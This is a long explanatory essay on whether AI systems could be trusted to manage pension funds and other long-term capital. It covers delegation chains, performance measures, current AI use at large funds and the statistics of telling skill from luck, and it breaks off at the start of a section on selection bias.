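# Whether advanced AI could be trusted to manage pension funds and other long-term capital

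## What a pension fund decides and how AI is used in it now

A pension fund is a pool of money that gives people an income after they stop working. Workers and their employers pay into it over a career, and the fund invests the money in shares, bonds, property and other assets until the pensions are due. The 300 largest funds held a record $27.7 trillion in 2025, according to Institutional Investor's *The World’s Largest Pensions Are Hiring for an AI Future*. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, and university endowments do much the same with money that nobody expects to spend soon.

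Very few of the people who own this money make the investment decisions themselves. So far they have delegated them to other people, who now use a good deal of software. Whether AI could take over from those people is hard to answer as a single question, because "managing a pension fund" covers jobs as different as deciding how much risk a country's retirement savings should take and choosing the hour at which to sell a block of shares.

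### Who pays in and who bears the loss

Pension schemes come in two main forms, and the difference lies in who loses when the investments do badly.

In a defined-benefit scheme, the employer promises a pension set by a formula. A common formula gives a sixtieth of salary for each year of service, so thirty years of work earn half the salary for life. The fund owes that amount whatever the markets do, and if its assets fall short, the employer normally has to pay in more (in a public scheme, that means taxpayers). For example, the Norges Bank Pension Fund, which Norway's central bank runs for its own staff, must always hold enough capital to cover the pension rights its members have built up, according to its *Investment Strategy and Sustainability Information*. The usual measure of whether a fund can cover its promises is the funding ratio, which is its assets divided by the present value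 of the pensions it has promised. A fund with 90 in assets against 100 in promises has a ratio of 0.9.

A defined-contribution scheme doesn't promise a set pension. Each member has an account and retires on whatever the contributions have grown to, so the member bears any investment losses. Most of Australia's compulsory "superannuation" system works this way. Members can often choose an investment option, which the fund then manages for them. Morningstar's *Aware Super MySuper Lifecycle Mng 61 Sup* describes one option at Aware Super, a large Australian fund, that starts with mostly growth assets and moves a step toward safer ones each year as retirement approaches.

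Norway's Government Pension Fund Global fits neither form. It invests the country's oil and gas revenues and, despite its name, owes no pension to any particular person. Rankings still list it as the world's largest pension fund, and it publishes far more about its decisions than most funds do.

Pension funds have a long horizon because someone who joins a scheme at 25 may still draw a pension at 90, and the first year's contributions stay invested for about forty years before any are paid out. Small differences in annual return become large over that time. An investment of 1,000 grows to about 7,040 in forty years at 5% a year, but to about 4,800 at 4%, roughly a third less. A fund that rarely has to sell can also buy when others are forced to sell. *Strategy 28*, the 2026–28 plan of Norges Bank Investment Management, the fund-management arm of Norway's central bank, lists this among the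 fund's main advantages. The drawback of a long horizon is that a member may learn only at 65 that a decision made at 35 was a poor one, when it is too late to make it again.

### The layers of decision

A pension fund makes decisions in layers, and each layer limits the ones below it. The top layer is the fund's objectives, which set the return it needs, how large a loss it can stand, and what it may own. The trustees, or equivalent governing board, write these into an investment policy statement. The next layer is strategic asset allocation, the long-term split between broad classes such as shares, bonds and property. The fund then chooses managers for each part of the portfolio, either its own staff or outside firms. The managers choose individual securities, such as a particular company's shares. Finally, traders decide when, how fast and through whom to buy and sell.

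*The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes how the allocation layer usually works. Staff or consultants estimate each asset class's expected return and volatility (the standard deviation of returns), and the correlations between classes. From these estimates they calculate target weights within the policy statement's limits. An investment committee reviews the result, typically once a quarter or twice a year. It often sees only one recommended portfolio, because comparing many methods takes staff too long.

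A chain of delegation already exists. Members rely on trustees, many of whom are not investment professionals. Trustees rely on consultants for advice about allocation and which managers to hire, and the managers make the daily choices. Each link has a principal, whose money is at stake, and a manager, who decides on the principal's behalf and usually knows more about what is going on.

Norway's fund has a clear chain of delegation. The people own the fund through parliament and government. The Ministry of Finance writes the mandate and delegates management to the central bank, whose investment arm, Norges Bank Investment Management, divides the work among its portfolio managers. It also hires outside firms, which held 111 mandates covering about 5% of the fund at the end of 2025, according to its *Strategy 25 close out report*. The arrangement is tolerable because the ministry limits the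 discretion it delegates. It sets a reference portfolio of 70% shares and 30% bonds, caps unlisted property at 7% of the fund and renewable energy infrastructure at 2%, and limits how far the fund's return may be expected to differ from the reference portfolio's. An AI system could in principle take any role in such a chain, but the stakes would differ enormously between roles.

### How funds measure a manager

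A principal judges a manager's return against a reference portfolio or index, called the benchmark. The cheapest alternative to a skilled manager is an index fund, which holds what the benchmark holds in the same proportions. The usual measures of a manager's performance are all meant to separate what the manager added from what the index fund would have returned.

A fund's alpha is the return left over after removing the part that market exposure explains. Suppose cash pays 3% a year, the benchmark returns 7% a year on average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a fund returns 8%. The fund's beta is the sensitivity of its return to the return of the market, which the benchmark represents here. If the beta is 1.1, the fund tends to beat cash by 11 points when the benchmark beats cash by 10. Some of the fund's one-point lead over the benchmark then comes from taking more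 market risk, and the trustees could have earned that part by borrowing a little and buying more of the index.

| Measure | Calculation for the example fund | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Return above benchmark | 8 − 7 | 1 point |
| Alpha | 8 − [3 + 1.1 × (7 − 3)] | 0.6 points |
| Tracking error | yearly standard deviation of the gap between fund and benchmark | 2 points |
| Information ratio | 1 ÷ 2 | 0.5 |
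| Sharpe ratio of the fund | (8 − 3) ÷ 11.1 | 0.45 |
| Sharpe ratio of the benchmark | (7 − 3) ÷ 10 | 0.40 |

Tracking error measures how much the gap between the fund's return and the benchmark's varies from year to year. With an average gap of 1 point and a tracking error of 2, the fund ends about two years in three between 1 point behind the benchmark and 3 points ahead. The information ratio divides the average gap by the tracking error, which gives 0.5 here. It counts the whole point, including the 0.4 that came from extra market exposure, so it can make a manager look better simply for taking more risk than the benchmark. The Sharpe ratio leaves the benchmark out and divides the average return above cash by the yearly standard deviation of that excess return. For the example fund, that standard deviation is 11.1 points, which follows from the beta of 1.1 and the tracking error of 2.

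Real figures for a very large fund are smaller. From 2023 to 2025 the Norwegian fund returned 14.77% a year, 0.31 points a year less than its benchmark. Its tracking error was 0.33 points, while its mandate limits expected tracking error to 1.25 points. That gives an information ratio of about −0.9. Since the fund began, it has beaten the benchmark by 0.24 points a year. Nearly all of the return came from the ministry's choice of benchmark and from market movements, and the work of several hundred professionals changed it by a fraction of a point. Letting AI set the 70/30 split in such a fund would therefore be a much bigger step than letting it pick the shares.

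### Rules, statistical models and AI agents

Automation of some kind has been part of investing for a long time, and it helps to be exact about what is new.

Under a fixed rule, a fund takes a set action when a set condition is met. The Norwegian fund, for example, rebalances to its benchmark when rising share prices push it more than a preset distance from 70/30. Aware Super's yearly shift toward safer assets also follows a fixed rule. Anyone can read such a rule in advance and check afterwards whether the fund followed it.

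Older statistical models estimate quantities from data and use them to calculate a result. The standard example is mean-variance optimisation, which dates from 1952. It uses expected returns, volatilities and correlations to find the portfolio with the best trade-off between return and risk. The same inputs produce the same portfolio weights, so if a war interrupts oil supplies, the weights don't change until somebody changes the inputs.

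An AI agent is a software system built on a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text) that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and taking actions. It can search for data, run an optimiser, check the output, try another method if the output looks wrong, and write a memo about what it did. The arithmetic may well stay in ordinary code, as it does in the system that Ang and colleagues built, while the agent adds judgment that nobody can fully write down beforehand.

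In an article published in the *Financial Analysts Journal* on 30 November 2026, Ang and colleagues divided strategic asset allocation among 44 AI agents. One agent classifies the state of the economy, others estimate returns for each asset class, 21 propose portfolios by different methods and criticise each other's proposals, and a final agent combines the proposals and writes a memo for the board.

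In a trial run in March 2026, the agent for US growth shares could draw on several standard methods, which estimated yearly returns of between 3.2% and 13.3%. A mechanical blend of these estimates, weighted by confidence, gave 8.2%. The agent settled on 6.2% because the shares were expensive. It put 60% of the weight on methods based on valuation and 5% on the historical average, and gave its reasons in writing. The only hard constraint was that its estimate had to lie within the range of the candidate methods. Human strategists could disagree about that choice. The same system might also produce a different number if run again, whereas a rule or an optimiser would not.

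In this design, humans still write the policy statement and the board still approves the result. Ang and colleagues present the run as an illustration, not as evidence of good returns. All three are co-founders of Altbridge, which sells such systems. The design is a fairly complete sketch of how a fund would delegate asset allocation to AI, and none of the large funds below has described doing anything close to it.

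### What large funds do with AI now

Nearly every use of AI that large funds have announced is assistance, where the system's output goes to a person who decides what to do. Reports of funds "using AI to invest" tend not to distinguish this from authority, where the output takes effect unless someone steps in.

Norway's wealth fund has publicly gone furthest in using AI. At a seminar on 24 March 2026, its head of machine learning, Stian Kirkeberg, said that about half of its 700 staff were coding their own tools with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Reuters' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* lists the main uses as monitoring the 7,000 companies the fund invests in, simulating a contract negotiation and preparing for meetings. Kirkeberg expected the fund to eventually trust AI agents with some limited decisions under human supervision, but said it was not doing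 so yet. Officials said this was because the tools still make errors. Nicolai Tangen, the chief executive, added that a long-term investor is under less pressure to automate its decisions than a high-frequency trader. He named one exception, the use of AI to analyse when to trade.

Six weeks later, on 5 May, Tangen spoke more warmly about AI but described much the same division of labour between people and AI. In *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, Tangen (2026) told parliament that all 680 employees used AI daily, that productivity had risen by more than 20%, and that people were using AI as a tool and not giving way to it. The fund's strategy for 2026–28 takes the same position: "Technology will augment our judgment, not replace it." The fund nevertheless plans to give AI more of the routine work. European Pensions' *NBIM ‘all-in on AI’ as it publishes updated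 strategy* mentions a target of halving manual processes, partly by using "digital colleagues" for routine tasks.

Some of the fund's current uses of AI are already close to the border between assisting with decisions and making them. Norges Bank Investment Management reported in its review of 2023–25 that its AI models predict index changes, optimise the reinvestment of dividends and generate signals for investment decisions. These signals formally count as assistance, but if portfolio managers follow them nearly every time, that is hard to distinguish from the AI making the decision. There is no published figure for how often managers overrule a signal. The fund also automatically processes about 98% of its transactions after someone has decided on them. This figure could be mistaken for a measure of AI decision-making, but it was already 97.7% in 2022, before the current generation of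 agents.

It is unclear how much AI has earned the fund. The 20% productivity gain comes from a survey in which employees reported on their own work. Trading costs fell by about 30% between 2023 and 2025, a saving that Tangen put at NOK 4.8 billion and the fund's own review at NOK 5.8 billion. The review also credits reorganised trading teams, more block trades and better market conditions, so AI's share of the saving is unknown. AI has helped most visibly in trading, where less money is at stake than in the fund's other decisions. Even the higher figure is less than 0.03% of the fund's value, while real estate and other real assets reduced the fund's relative return by 0.39 percentage points a year over the same period.

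The fund's enthusiasm also warrants some caution. *Oljefondsjefen stilte opp for AI-reklame* (Nordseth, 2026) reported that Anthropic had quoted Tangen in its marketing as calling Claude indispensable and saying it had saved 213,000 working hours. The fund's head of communications conceded that the fund should have refused the request.

Australia's big funds are at an earlier stage. AustralianSuper, the largest, said in May 2026 that AI agents could reshape how it serves its members, but The Next Web's *Australia’s largest pension fund sees agentic AI as a disruption-class technology* found no specific uses or timetable. In November the fund combined the positions, transactions and exposures of its A$438 billion portfolio into a single record that investment teams can consult through the day. Chief Investment Officer's *AustralianSuper Launches a New Data Platform for $307.1B Portfolio* calls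 the new system a foundation for more automation. The system may matter more than an AI announcement, because an agent would need data on the whole portfolio to manage it.

Aware Super took a similar step in February, when it reorganised its investment divisions around a data platform for the whole fund (Aware Super, 2026). By November it was integrating AI across public and private assets to improve performance, according to *Aware Super ramps up AI adoption across A$248bn portfolio* (Shperlik, 2026). Its chief investment officer, Simon Warner, discussed the aim in the Thinking Ahead Institute's *Fireside chat charting AI in the investment industry with Aware Super*, which emphasised strengthening decision-making rather than replacing it. State Super, a smaller Australian fund, has a stricter limit and uses AI to test patterns of risk and correlation, but not to deliver "explicit investment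 outcomes".

American public pension plans' use of AI has grown quickly from a low base. In a 2026 study by the National Conference on Public Employee Retirement Systems, an industry association, 26.6% of plans used AI to model data on investment opportunities, up almost 24 percentage points from a year earlier. The association then asked 33 senior pension professionals about AI in more detail. Chief Investment Officer's *U.S. Public Pension Funds Consider AI for Productivity Uses* reports that 96% said human judgment was the main driver of decisions where they used AI, and 63% said the top barrier to using more of it was a lack of in-house expertise to evaluate or oversee the tools. The sample is small, and plans have good reason to tell a survey that humans are in charge. The admission about expertise is easier to believe because it is unflattering.

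None of these statements covers the outside firms that invest on a fund's behalf. People may make all of a pension fund's own decisions while AI agents still work on its money, because a manager it hired uses them. Institutional Investor's *Agents on the Org Chart*, a column from November 2026, describes a hypothetical pension fund in its final meeting with a hedge fund it is about to hire. The hedge fund's new organisation chart includes three AI agents: one drafts trade ideas, one monitors risk against the limits, and one reconciles positions and drafts the reports that the pension fund will read.

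## The argument for delegation and what trust would require

"Trust" is a vague word for what a pension fund has to decide when it hires a hedge fund run partly by AI agents. Trustees may believe the manager is skilled but doubt its honesty, or believe it is both skilled and honest but have no way to get the money back. The case for letting AI make pension decisions looks stronger or weaker depending on which of these is in doubt.

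### Four conditions of trust

A principal has good reason to trust a manager when four conditions hold:

- Competence: the manager's decisions serve the principal's goal at least as well as the available alternatives would.
- Fidelity: the manager pursues the principal's aims, even where its own interests or somebody else's point another way.
- Checkability: people other than the manager can find out whether it is competent and faithful, early enough to act on the answer.
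- Remedy: when things go wrong, the principal can remove the manager, and the loss doesn't simply fall on whoever was least able to prevent it.

Any of these can hold while the others fail. Paul Silvester, a former state treasurer of Connecticut, had a finance degree, an MBA and a professional qualification in investment analysis, and had worked in investment banking. In 1998 the state's pension funds put $27.5 million into a private equity fund called Keystone Venture V and got back about 8 cents on the dollar. Silvester later admitted in court to a scheme to deprive the state of "honest services" over that investment (Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh 2016, *Political Representation and Governance*). He had competence, at least on paper, but not fidelity. The court didn't convict him of taking bribes until 2003, and a conviction doesn't by itself recover a pension fund's losses.

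Fidelity without competence is more common and less scandalous than the reverse. Many American public plans reserve board seats for workers elected by their fellow members. Their own pensions are at stake, so their interests match the members' about as well as anyone's could. Their boards still choose somewhat worse private equity investments, and Andonov and colleagues attribute most or all of the gap to a lack of financial expertise.

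Checkability can fail even when nobody is dishonest. In *Cost, Performance, and Benchmark Bias of Public Pension Funds in the United States* (2022), Ennis compared 24 large funds with passive investing over the decade to June 2020 and found that they trailed it by 1.4% a year. The funds' own reports used benchmarks the funds had devised themselves and gave a significantly different picture, so a member who read only those reports could not have known about the shortfall. Checkability is also not enough on its own, since a fund that kept everything in cash for forty years would be easy to check but would provide a terrible pension.

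Members of a defined-benefit scheme have a good remedy however badly the manager performs, because the employer has to make up the shortfall. The scheme itself may have very little recourse. For example, private equity funds usually run for 10 to 12 years, with an option to extend, so a pension fund that loses faith in a manager in year three may have to wait many years to exit the investment.

### The case, premise by premise

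Some people in the industry think full delegation to AI is overdue. The essayist Angelo Calvello argued in 2025 that keeping AI as a co-pilot was the industry's choice, not a necessity. His follow-up in Institutional Investor, *Eighteen Months ago, I Wrote About How AI Agents Could Be Used* (2026), describes a precedent. In the 2000s, a European industrial conglomerate let an AI system, of a kind older than language models, forecast prices and optimise its pension fund's portfolio without human intervention at the point of decision. Calvello is an unpaid adviser to the Swiss asset manager that the system's builder now runs. He also says that most managers who claim to use AI agents use them only to work more efficiently.

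One company's willingness to delegate doesn't show that it was right to. The general argument goes roughly like this:

1. Human allocation of pension money has measurable failings.
2. An AI system could avoid some of them.
3. The system's new failings would cost less than the ones it removed.
4. Therefore, funds should delegate to it.

Critics can object to every step of this argument. The size of the human failings depends heavily on the period and the benchmark. Many of these failings seem to come from bad incentives and beliefs adopted from others, which more analysis may not cure. The new failings an AI system introduces might be rare and very large, so a few good years would reveal nothing about them. Even if all three premises are true, they don't justify delegating to an AI system, because a cheap index fund may avoid the same human failings and do better than an AI system that beats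 the trustees.

### How well people do the job

The clearest evidence about human decisions concerns the hiring and firing of outside managers. Goyal and Wahal (2008), in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors*, studied 3,400 plan sponsors (the employers, public bodies and other institutions behind the plans) from 1994 to 2003. Sponsors hired managers who had recently done very well, but the good results then stopped. In an earlier version of the study, which LeCompte summarises, newly hired managers of domestic shares had earned an excess return of 12.0% before the hire and 0.7% after it. Sponsors who fired one manager and hired another would have done no worse by keeping the first, so switching mostly wasted effort rather than losing money.

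A later study, *Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2024), comes closer to measuring a real loss because it compares the managers sponsors hired with those they could have hired instead. It covers 5,245 decisions by 1,336 American sponsors between 2002 and 2017, involving more than $1.1 trillion in listed shares and bonds. For each decision, the alternatives were the other managers offering the same style of investment in the same region and year. Over the next three years, the hired managers earned 0.93 percentage points less in total than the alternatives. Public pension plans accounted for all of the shortfall, at 1.17 points, or about 0.4 a year, so they would, on average, have done slightly better by choosing among the alternatives at random. Other sponsors' hires did about as well as the alternatives.

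Personal connections had a good deal to do with who got hired. A manager with a connection to someone at the sponsor was 18% more likely to win the mandate, and 69% more likely if the connection was strong. Moving from the bottom quarter of past performance to the top quarter raised the chances by only 29%. Goyal and colleagues looked for some benefit to the sponsors and found no higher returns, no lower fees and no better information ratios. One theory they cite is that investors put up with expensive managers because a trusted face makes risk easier to bear. That may be true, but it describes a feeling of trust, which a manager can inspire without meeting any of the four conditions. (A fluent AI system could presumably inspire it too.)

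Political boards do more damage. Andonov and colleagues studied private equity, broadly defined to include venture capital and real estate. Their sample covered 210 public funds and more than 13,000 investments from 1990 to 2011, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Why Politics Has No Place on Pension Boards*. They measured performance by the internal rate of return, which is the yearly return adjusted for when money went in and came out. The return was 0.9 percentage points a year lower for every extra ten percentage points of board seats held by officials whom other officials had appointed. It was 0.5 points lower for officials who sat on the board because of their office, and 0.2 to 0.4 points lower for elected plan members.

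The officials scored moderately well on financial expertise, so ignorance doesn't explain their results. Their boards favoured funds based in their own state and inexperienced managers with few other investors, and results were worse where the finance industry had given more to the officials' campaigns. The study is observational, so something else about these plans might be responsible. But most of the laws that set who sits on a board are decades older than the investments, so bad returns are unlikely to have produced the political boards. The pattern also appears when plans in the same state are compared.

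These studies each isolate one kind of decision. Members care about the total return, which has been better than the studies might suggest. *How Do Public Pension Plan Returns Compare to Simple Index Investing?* (Aubry and Yin, 2024) compared 145 American public plans with a portfolio of 60% US shares and 40% US bonds, less a fee of 0.10% a year. From 2000 to 2023, the plans and the portfolio returned almost the same amount, about 6.1% a year.

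| Source | Funds | Period | Yearly gap to the index portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aubry and Yin | 145 | 2000–2023 | −0.03 points |
| of which | | 2000–2007 | +1.74 |
| | | 2007–2014 | −1.30 |
| | | 2014–2023 | −0.44 |
| Ennis | 24 | 2010–2020 | −1.4 |

The comparison supports defenders of active management if it ends in 2007 and critics if it starts then. It also slightly overstates the funds' performance, because it leaves out some staff costs and some unreported fees on private assets.

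Researchers also disagree about how to measure the funds' performance. Swedroe, in *The Long-Run Performance of US Public Pension Funds*, describes a 2025 study in which Ennis found that 54 funds trailed their benchmarks by 1.0 percentage point a year from 2001 to 2023. Cliffwater, an investment firm that sells a private credit fund, found that state plans beat an index portfolio by 0.63 points a year over nearly the same period. Cliffwater attributes the disagreement mainly to an adjustment Ennis made. Ennis thought the reported values of private assets were wrong, and so lowered the funds' reported returns by 10 points for 2022 and raised them by 4 for 2023. Spread over 22 years, the net six points is only about 0.3 a year, far less than the gap between the two results. Lowering the 2022 returns would also make the funds look riskier and so raise the benchmark they are measured against,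 which may explain some of the rest.

The problem Ennis corrected for is real, even if the size of the correction is debatable. Florida's retirement system reported a loss of 6.3% for the year to June 2022, using private equity and real estate values that were several months old. Aubry and Yin put the loss at 8.5% using values for the right date. Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2026* (2026) estimates that a record share of public pension assets, more than 27%, now has valuations that could be too high or too low.

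The newest figures are inconclusive. Callan's *How Your Public DB Plan Compares* (2026) puts the median public plan's return at 14.7% for the year to June 2026. Shares in large American companies returned 22.3% and bonds 3.8%, so a mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds would have returned 14.9%. Equable Institute projected an average of only 9.4% for fiscal 2026, but it used a wider set of plans whose years end in different months. Small plans, which hold few private assets, did best over the year, but large plans did better over ten years.

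Canada's big pension funds, which run much of their money in-house, had a poor year. The Public Sector Pension Investment Board earned 6.5% while its benchmark returned 13.1%, according to Pension Pulse's *A Discussion With PSP Investments' CEO on Their Fiscal Year 2026 Results* (2026). The Deep Dive's *Canada’s Retirement Backstop Misses Its Own Benchmark Again* reports that the Canada Pension Plan's fund trailed its benchmark by more than five percentage points. But a single year in which share prices rose faster than private assets is weak evidence of either skill or a lack of it.

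The premise about human failings therefore holds in a modest form. People make certain kinds of pension decisions badly, and public plans as a group have paid for a great deal of professional management without clearly beating a portfolio that needs almost none. The cost is between zero and about one percentage point a year.

### Is attention what's missing?

The best-developed argument that AI could do better is that human attention is scarce. Ang and colleagues argue that this scarcity limits institutional investing more than data or models do. They estimate that a chief investment officer can oversee perhaps 10 to 15 departments and that an analyst can follow 10 to 20 companies closely. An investment committee's decisions have to last until its next meeting, whereas software agents can work on everything at once. Ang and colleagues claim only that this makes the process broader and faster,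 and leave open whether it makes the process better.

An AI system probably is better at some tasks, such as the search for an outside manager. The average candidate in the study by Goyal and colleagues had about a 1% chance of selection, so a typical search had something like a hundred eligible firms, of which the sponsor interviewed perhaps two to five. An AI system could read everything that all hundred had filed, and it would have no personal ties to any of them, which should remove the advantage of being well connected. It is much less clear that it would find better managers, because sponsors relied most on past returns, which did little to predict future ones. Reading the filings more carefully would help only if they contained better predictors.

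The Canada Pension Plan has come close to testing this with human attention. It began moving toward active management in 2006, and its staff grew from about 100 to more than 2,000. Aubry and Yin note that the fund ended up slightly behind its target index portfolio over the period. This is only one fund, and its extra staff had to earn back their salaries, whereas AI agents would cover their own costs more easily. Still, if attention had been the main constraint, a twentyfold increase in staff should have produced some visible benefit.

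One reason the benefit of delegation might not show up is that long-run returns are very hard to estimate. When the estimates are poor, a crude rule such as holding equal amounts of everything tends to beat careful optimisation, because the optimiser puts too much into assets whose returns have been overestimated. Ang and colleagues acknowledge this, and the trial run of their 44-agent system offers some slight support. After all the proposals and reviews, the recommended portfolio had an expected tracking error of just 2.41 points against a plain 60/40 mix. That may well be a sensible portfolio, but trustees could have quickly reached a similar one themselves.

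The bigger difficulty is that most of the failings researchers have measured don't seem to come from a shortage of analysis. For example, the share of American public plans' risky assets held in "alternatives" (private equity, real estate and hedge funds) rose from 14% in 2001 to 39% in 2021. *Explaining the Rise in Alternative Investments in Public Pension Plans* (Begenau, Liang and Siriwardane, 2026) attributes this to a change in beliefs, as plans came to expect higher risk-adjusted returns from alternatives than from listed shares. It found almost no relation between underfunding and the use of alternatives, contrary to the usual explanation that underfunded plans were gambling to catch up.

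They seem to have picked up these beliefs rather haphazardly. Plans with more optimistic consultants held more alternatives. When a plan's geographical neighbours raised their allocation to alternatives by 10 percentage points, the plan raised its own by about 7. Plans that had bought into equities in the late 1990s, shortly before the crash, moved further into alternatives over the next twenty years than plans that had bought earlier. The plans with the most alternatives have not clearly outperformed the rest, although Begenau and colleagues say that nobody can yet tell whether the beliefs were rational.

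An AI system has the advantage of having no bad memories of 2001 and no concern for what the plan in the next state is doing. But a language model's training text includes what consultants and pension funds have published about alternative investments, so it could easily absorb the same beliefs from that text.

An AI system would not keep politics out of a pension board's decisions. The board would still choose the vendor, and vendors could court its members at conferences, as others already do. The board would also write the investment policy statement, and a system that faithfully followed it would favour local property developers if instructed to. To remove this failing, a fund would have to take decisions away from the board altogether, which it could already do by buying index funds.

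Lower costs might be the most reliable benefit of using AI, and they are a better argument for delegation than the one about attention, though a less exciting one. State pension systems reported an average of 0.35% of assets in fees and investment expenses in 2022, up 35% since 2006, according to Pew Charitable Trusts (2025). If AI agents did the same work equally well for half the price, members would gain nearly 0.2% of assets a year without anyone having to beat the market.

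### What the new failings would have to cost

The premise that AI's new failings would cost less than the old ones is the hardest to test, because nobody has the data. It is still possible to work out how small the new failings would need to be.

Suppose human failings cost a fund one point of return a year, the higher end of the range above, and an AI system removes them completely but adds a risk of a disaster that destroys half the fund. The gain and the expected loss cancel out if the disaster has a 2% chance each year, or once in fifty years. If human failings cost only 0.3 points a year, the break-even chance falls to 0.6%, or about once in 170 years. Trustees could not tell from a few good years of results whether the actual risk was above or below the break-even level.

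The example is harsh in that it leaves out the limits funds set on their managers. A system allowed to stray only slightly from its benchmark can't lose half the fund while the benchmark holds up, though the same limit caps what it can gain. People also cause disasters occasionally, so only the added risk should count against the AI.

Some of the risk may be new. In July 2026 the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, published a critique of Ang and colleagues on its blog. The critique points out that one agent's mistake can pass down a long chain of other agents, each treating it as fact. If the first agent misreads the policy statement, every later one may optimise for the wrong thing. Agents that review each other's work tend to approve it, particularly when they run on the same model, and adding reviewers may produce agreement sooner without making it more accurate.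 The critique also cites evidence that portfolios built with language models do well in calm markets and worse in turbulent ones, when poor performance does a fund the most harm. Human committees also fall into groupthink, but they do so slowly enough to give somebody time to object.

### The index fund as a rival

Millions of people already let a mechanical procedure, such as an index fund, manage their retirement savings. A target-date fund, like the lifecycle option at Aware Super, also sets the allocation, moving its members' savings from shares toward bonds on a published timetable. Nobody looks at the markets each year and decides whether the move is wise. If people accept this, it seems odd for them to object to a system that can think about what it is doing.

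The usual explanation for why savers trust these funds is that the rules are simple, cheap and predictable. Predictability matters more than simplicity. Few savers could explain how an index provider chooses companies, or why a timetable reaches a particular mix of shares and bonds at 60, so their trust can't depend on understanding the rules. But they, a journalist or a regulator can compare an index fund's return with the index and see within minutes whether the fund tracked it as promised. Low fees matter because they let savers keep nearly all of that return. The average index fund charged about 0.05% in 2022.

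An index fund also meets the four conditions, because it leaves very little to the manager. Running it takes hardly any skill, and a disloyal manager has few decisions in which to hide disloyalty. The fund is easy to check, and an unhappy investor can usually sell within a day. The people who wrote the fund's rules made the remaining judgments, and if they gave a target-date fund a bad timetable, the fund will follow it for forty years.

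An AI agent might match the index fund on cost, but it is less predictable. Its answers can vary from one run to the next, and once a provider retires a model, as Ang and colleagues point out, nobody can exactly repeat the run behind an old decision. More fundamentally, trustees would use an agent for its judgment in situations that a rule doesn't cover. If they could predict its every decision, a rule would do the same job for less money.

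People trust index funds because they are simple and predictable. An AI agent is neither, so it has to earn trust as human managers do. Funds have given those managers trillions of dollars even though they aren't simple or predictable either. As a partial exception, a fund could ask an AI system to design a rule, have people examine it, and then run it with no further AI involvement. Trustees could check the rule much as they check an index fund, but they would give up the agent's ability to respond when circumstances change.

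Choosing index funds doesn't settle how much risk a pension fund should take, which is the decision that matters most. A portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds suits some schemes but would be too risky or too cautious for others, depending on when the pensions fall due and what the employer can afford. An AI system that picks securities and outside managers has to beat an index fund that costs almost nothing, while one that sets the overall level of risk competes with trustees and their consultants. There is less evidence that people make this decision about risk badly, because each fund makes it only a few times in a generation.

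## How long a track record must be to show skill

Trustees who hire an AI system to manage money will want to judge it by its results, as they judge human managers. But for both people and software, five years of beating a benchmark is too short a record to distinguish skill from luck, unless the skill is exceptional.

### The basic calculation

In any one year, the gap between a manager's return and the benchmark's is part skill and part luck. Let α be the gap that skill alone would produce on average, for a manager with the same market exposure as the benchmark, and let ω be the tracking error. Good and bad luck partly cancel over time, so after T years the average gap has a standard error (its typical distance from α) of ω ÷ √T. The t-statistic divides the average gap by that standard error, so its expected value is:

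t = α ÷ (ω ÷ √T) = information ratio × √T

Researchers conventionally require a t-statistic of at least 2 before they treat a record as evidence of skill, because a manager with no skill has about a 5% chance of scoring above 2 or below −2.

A manager who adds 1 percentage point a year with a tracking error of 4 points has an information ratio of 0.25. For the *expected* t-statistic to reach 2, √T has to be 8, so T is 64 years. But a manager with this much skill still has about an even chance of falling short of 2 after 64 years. For an 80% chance of passing the test (known as its power), the expected t-statistic has to be about 2.8, which takes about 125 years.

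Doubling the information ratio cuts the time needed to show skill by three quarters. The example fund in the first section had a ratio of 0.5, so it would need 16 years, or 31 years for an 80% chance of showing skill. Counting only its alpha of 0.6 points, with about 1.7 points of remaining noise, the ratio is 0.35 and the fund would need 33 years.

| Information ratio | Years until the expected t is 2 | Years for an 80% chance of detection |
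|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 125 |
| 0.35 | 33 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 31 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 |

A person who manages money for forty years with a ratio of 0.25 will probably retire without having proved anything.

Even a manager who passes the test may be more likely to be lucky than skilled. Suppose that one manager in ten has an information ratio of 0.5 and the rest have no skill. The trustees look at five-year records and accept any result that an unskilled manager would have only a 5% chance of reaching. Out of 100 managers, about three of the ten skilled ones pass, and so do four or five of the ninety unskilled ones, so most of those who pass were lucky. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, list five common errors in judging performance, one of which is to confuse the chance that luck would produce a result with the chance that the result was luck. O'Connor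 (2024), in *Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio*, points out that low power adds to the problem, because an investor who misses a skilled manager goes on to examine others, and each one is another chance to pick somebody lucky.

### Why daily data don't help

Daily returns give trustees some 250 times as many observations a year as yearly returns do. Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, showed that this makes estimates of volatility more accurate but not estimates of the average return. The average return over a period depends only on the starting value, the ending value and the time between them, because the values in between cancel out when the (logarithmic) returns are added up. Daily data improve the estimate of volatility because each day's move is a new sample of how much prices move. By Merton's calculation, an estimate of variance from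 yearly data has an error about nineteen times as large as one from daily data over the same years.

Merton's data covered the New York Stock Exchange from 1926 to 1978. Shares beat Treasury bills by an average of 8.15% a year, with a standard deviation of 20.4%. Even after 52 years, the standard error of that average was about 2.8 percentage points. Merton fitted three models of the expected return, whose averages ran from 8.3% to 12.0%, and thought it unlikely that the data could reject any of them.

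An AI system that sets a fund's allocation has to make estimates of this kind. For example, the 44-agent system estimated a return of 6.2% for US growth shares, while the mechanical blend gave 8.2%. If those shares have a volatility of 20% a year, it would take about 400 years of returns to tell which estimate was closer.

Long horizons make the shortage of data worse. A thirty-year record contains 21 ten-year periods that begin on 1 January, but neighbouring periods share nine of their ten years. A fund that cares about ten-year returns therefore has only three non-overlapping observations after thirty years, and a single crash can dominate one of them.

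### The best of a hundred

The calculation so far assumes that the trustees picked the manager without looking at its record. Usually they pick it from a long list because of its record, and the same results are then much weaker evidence of skill.

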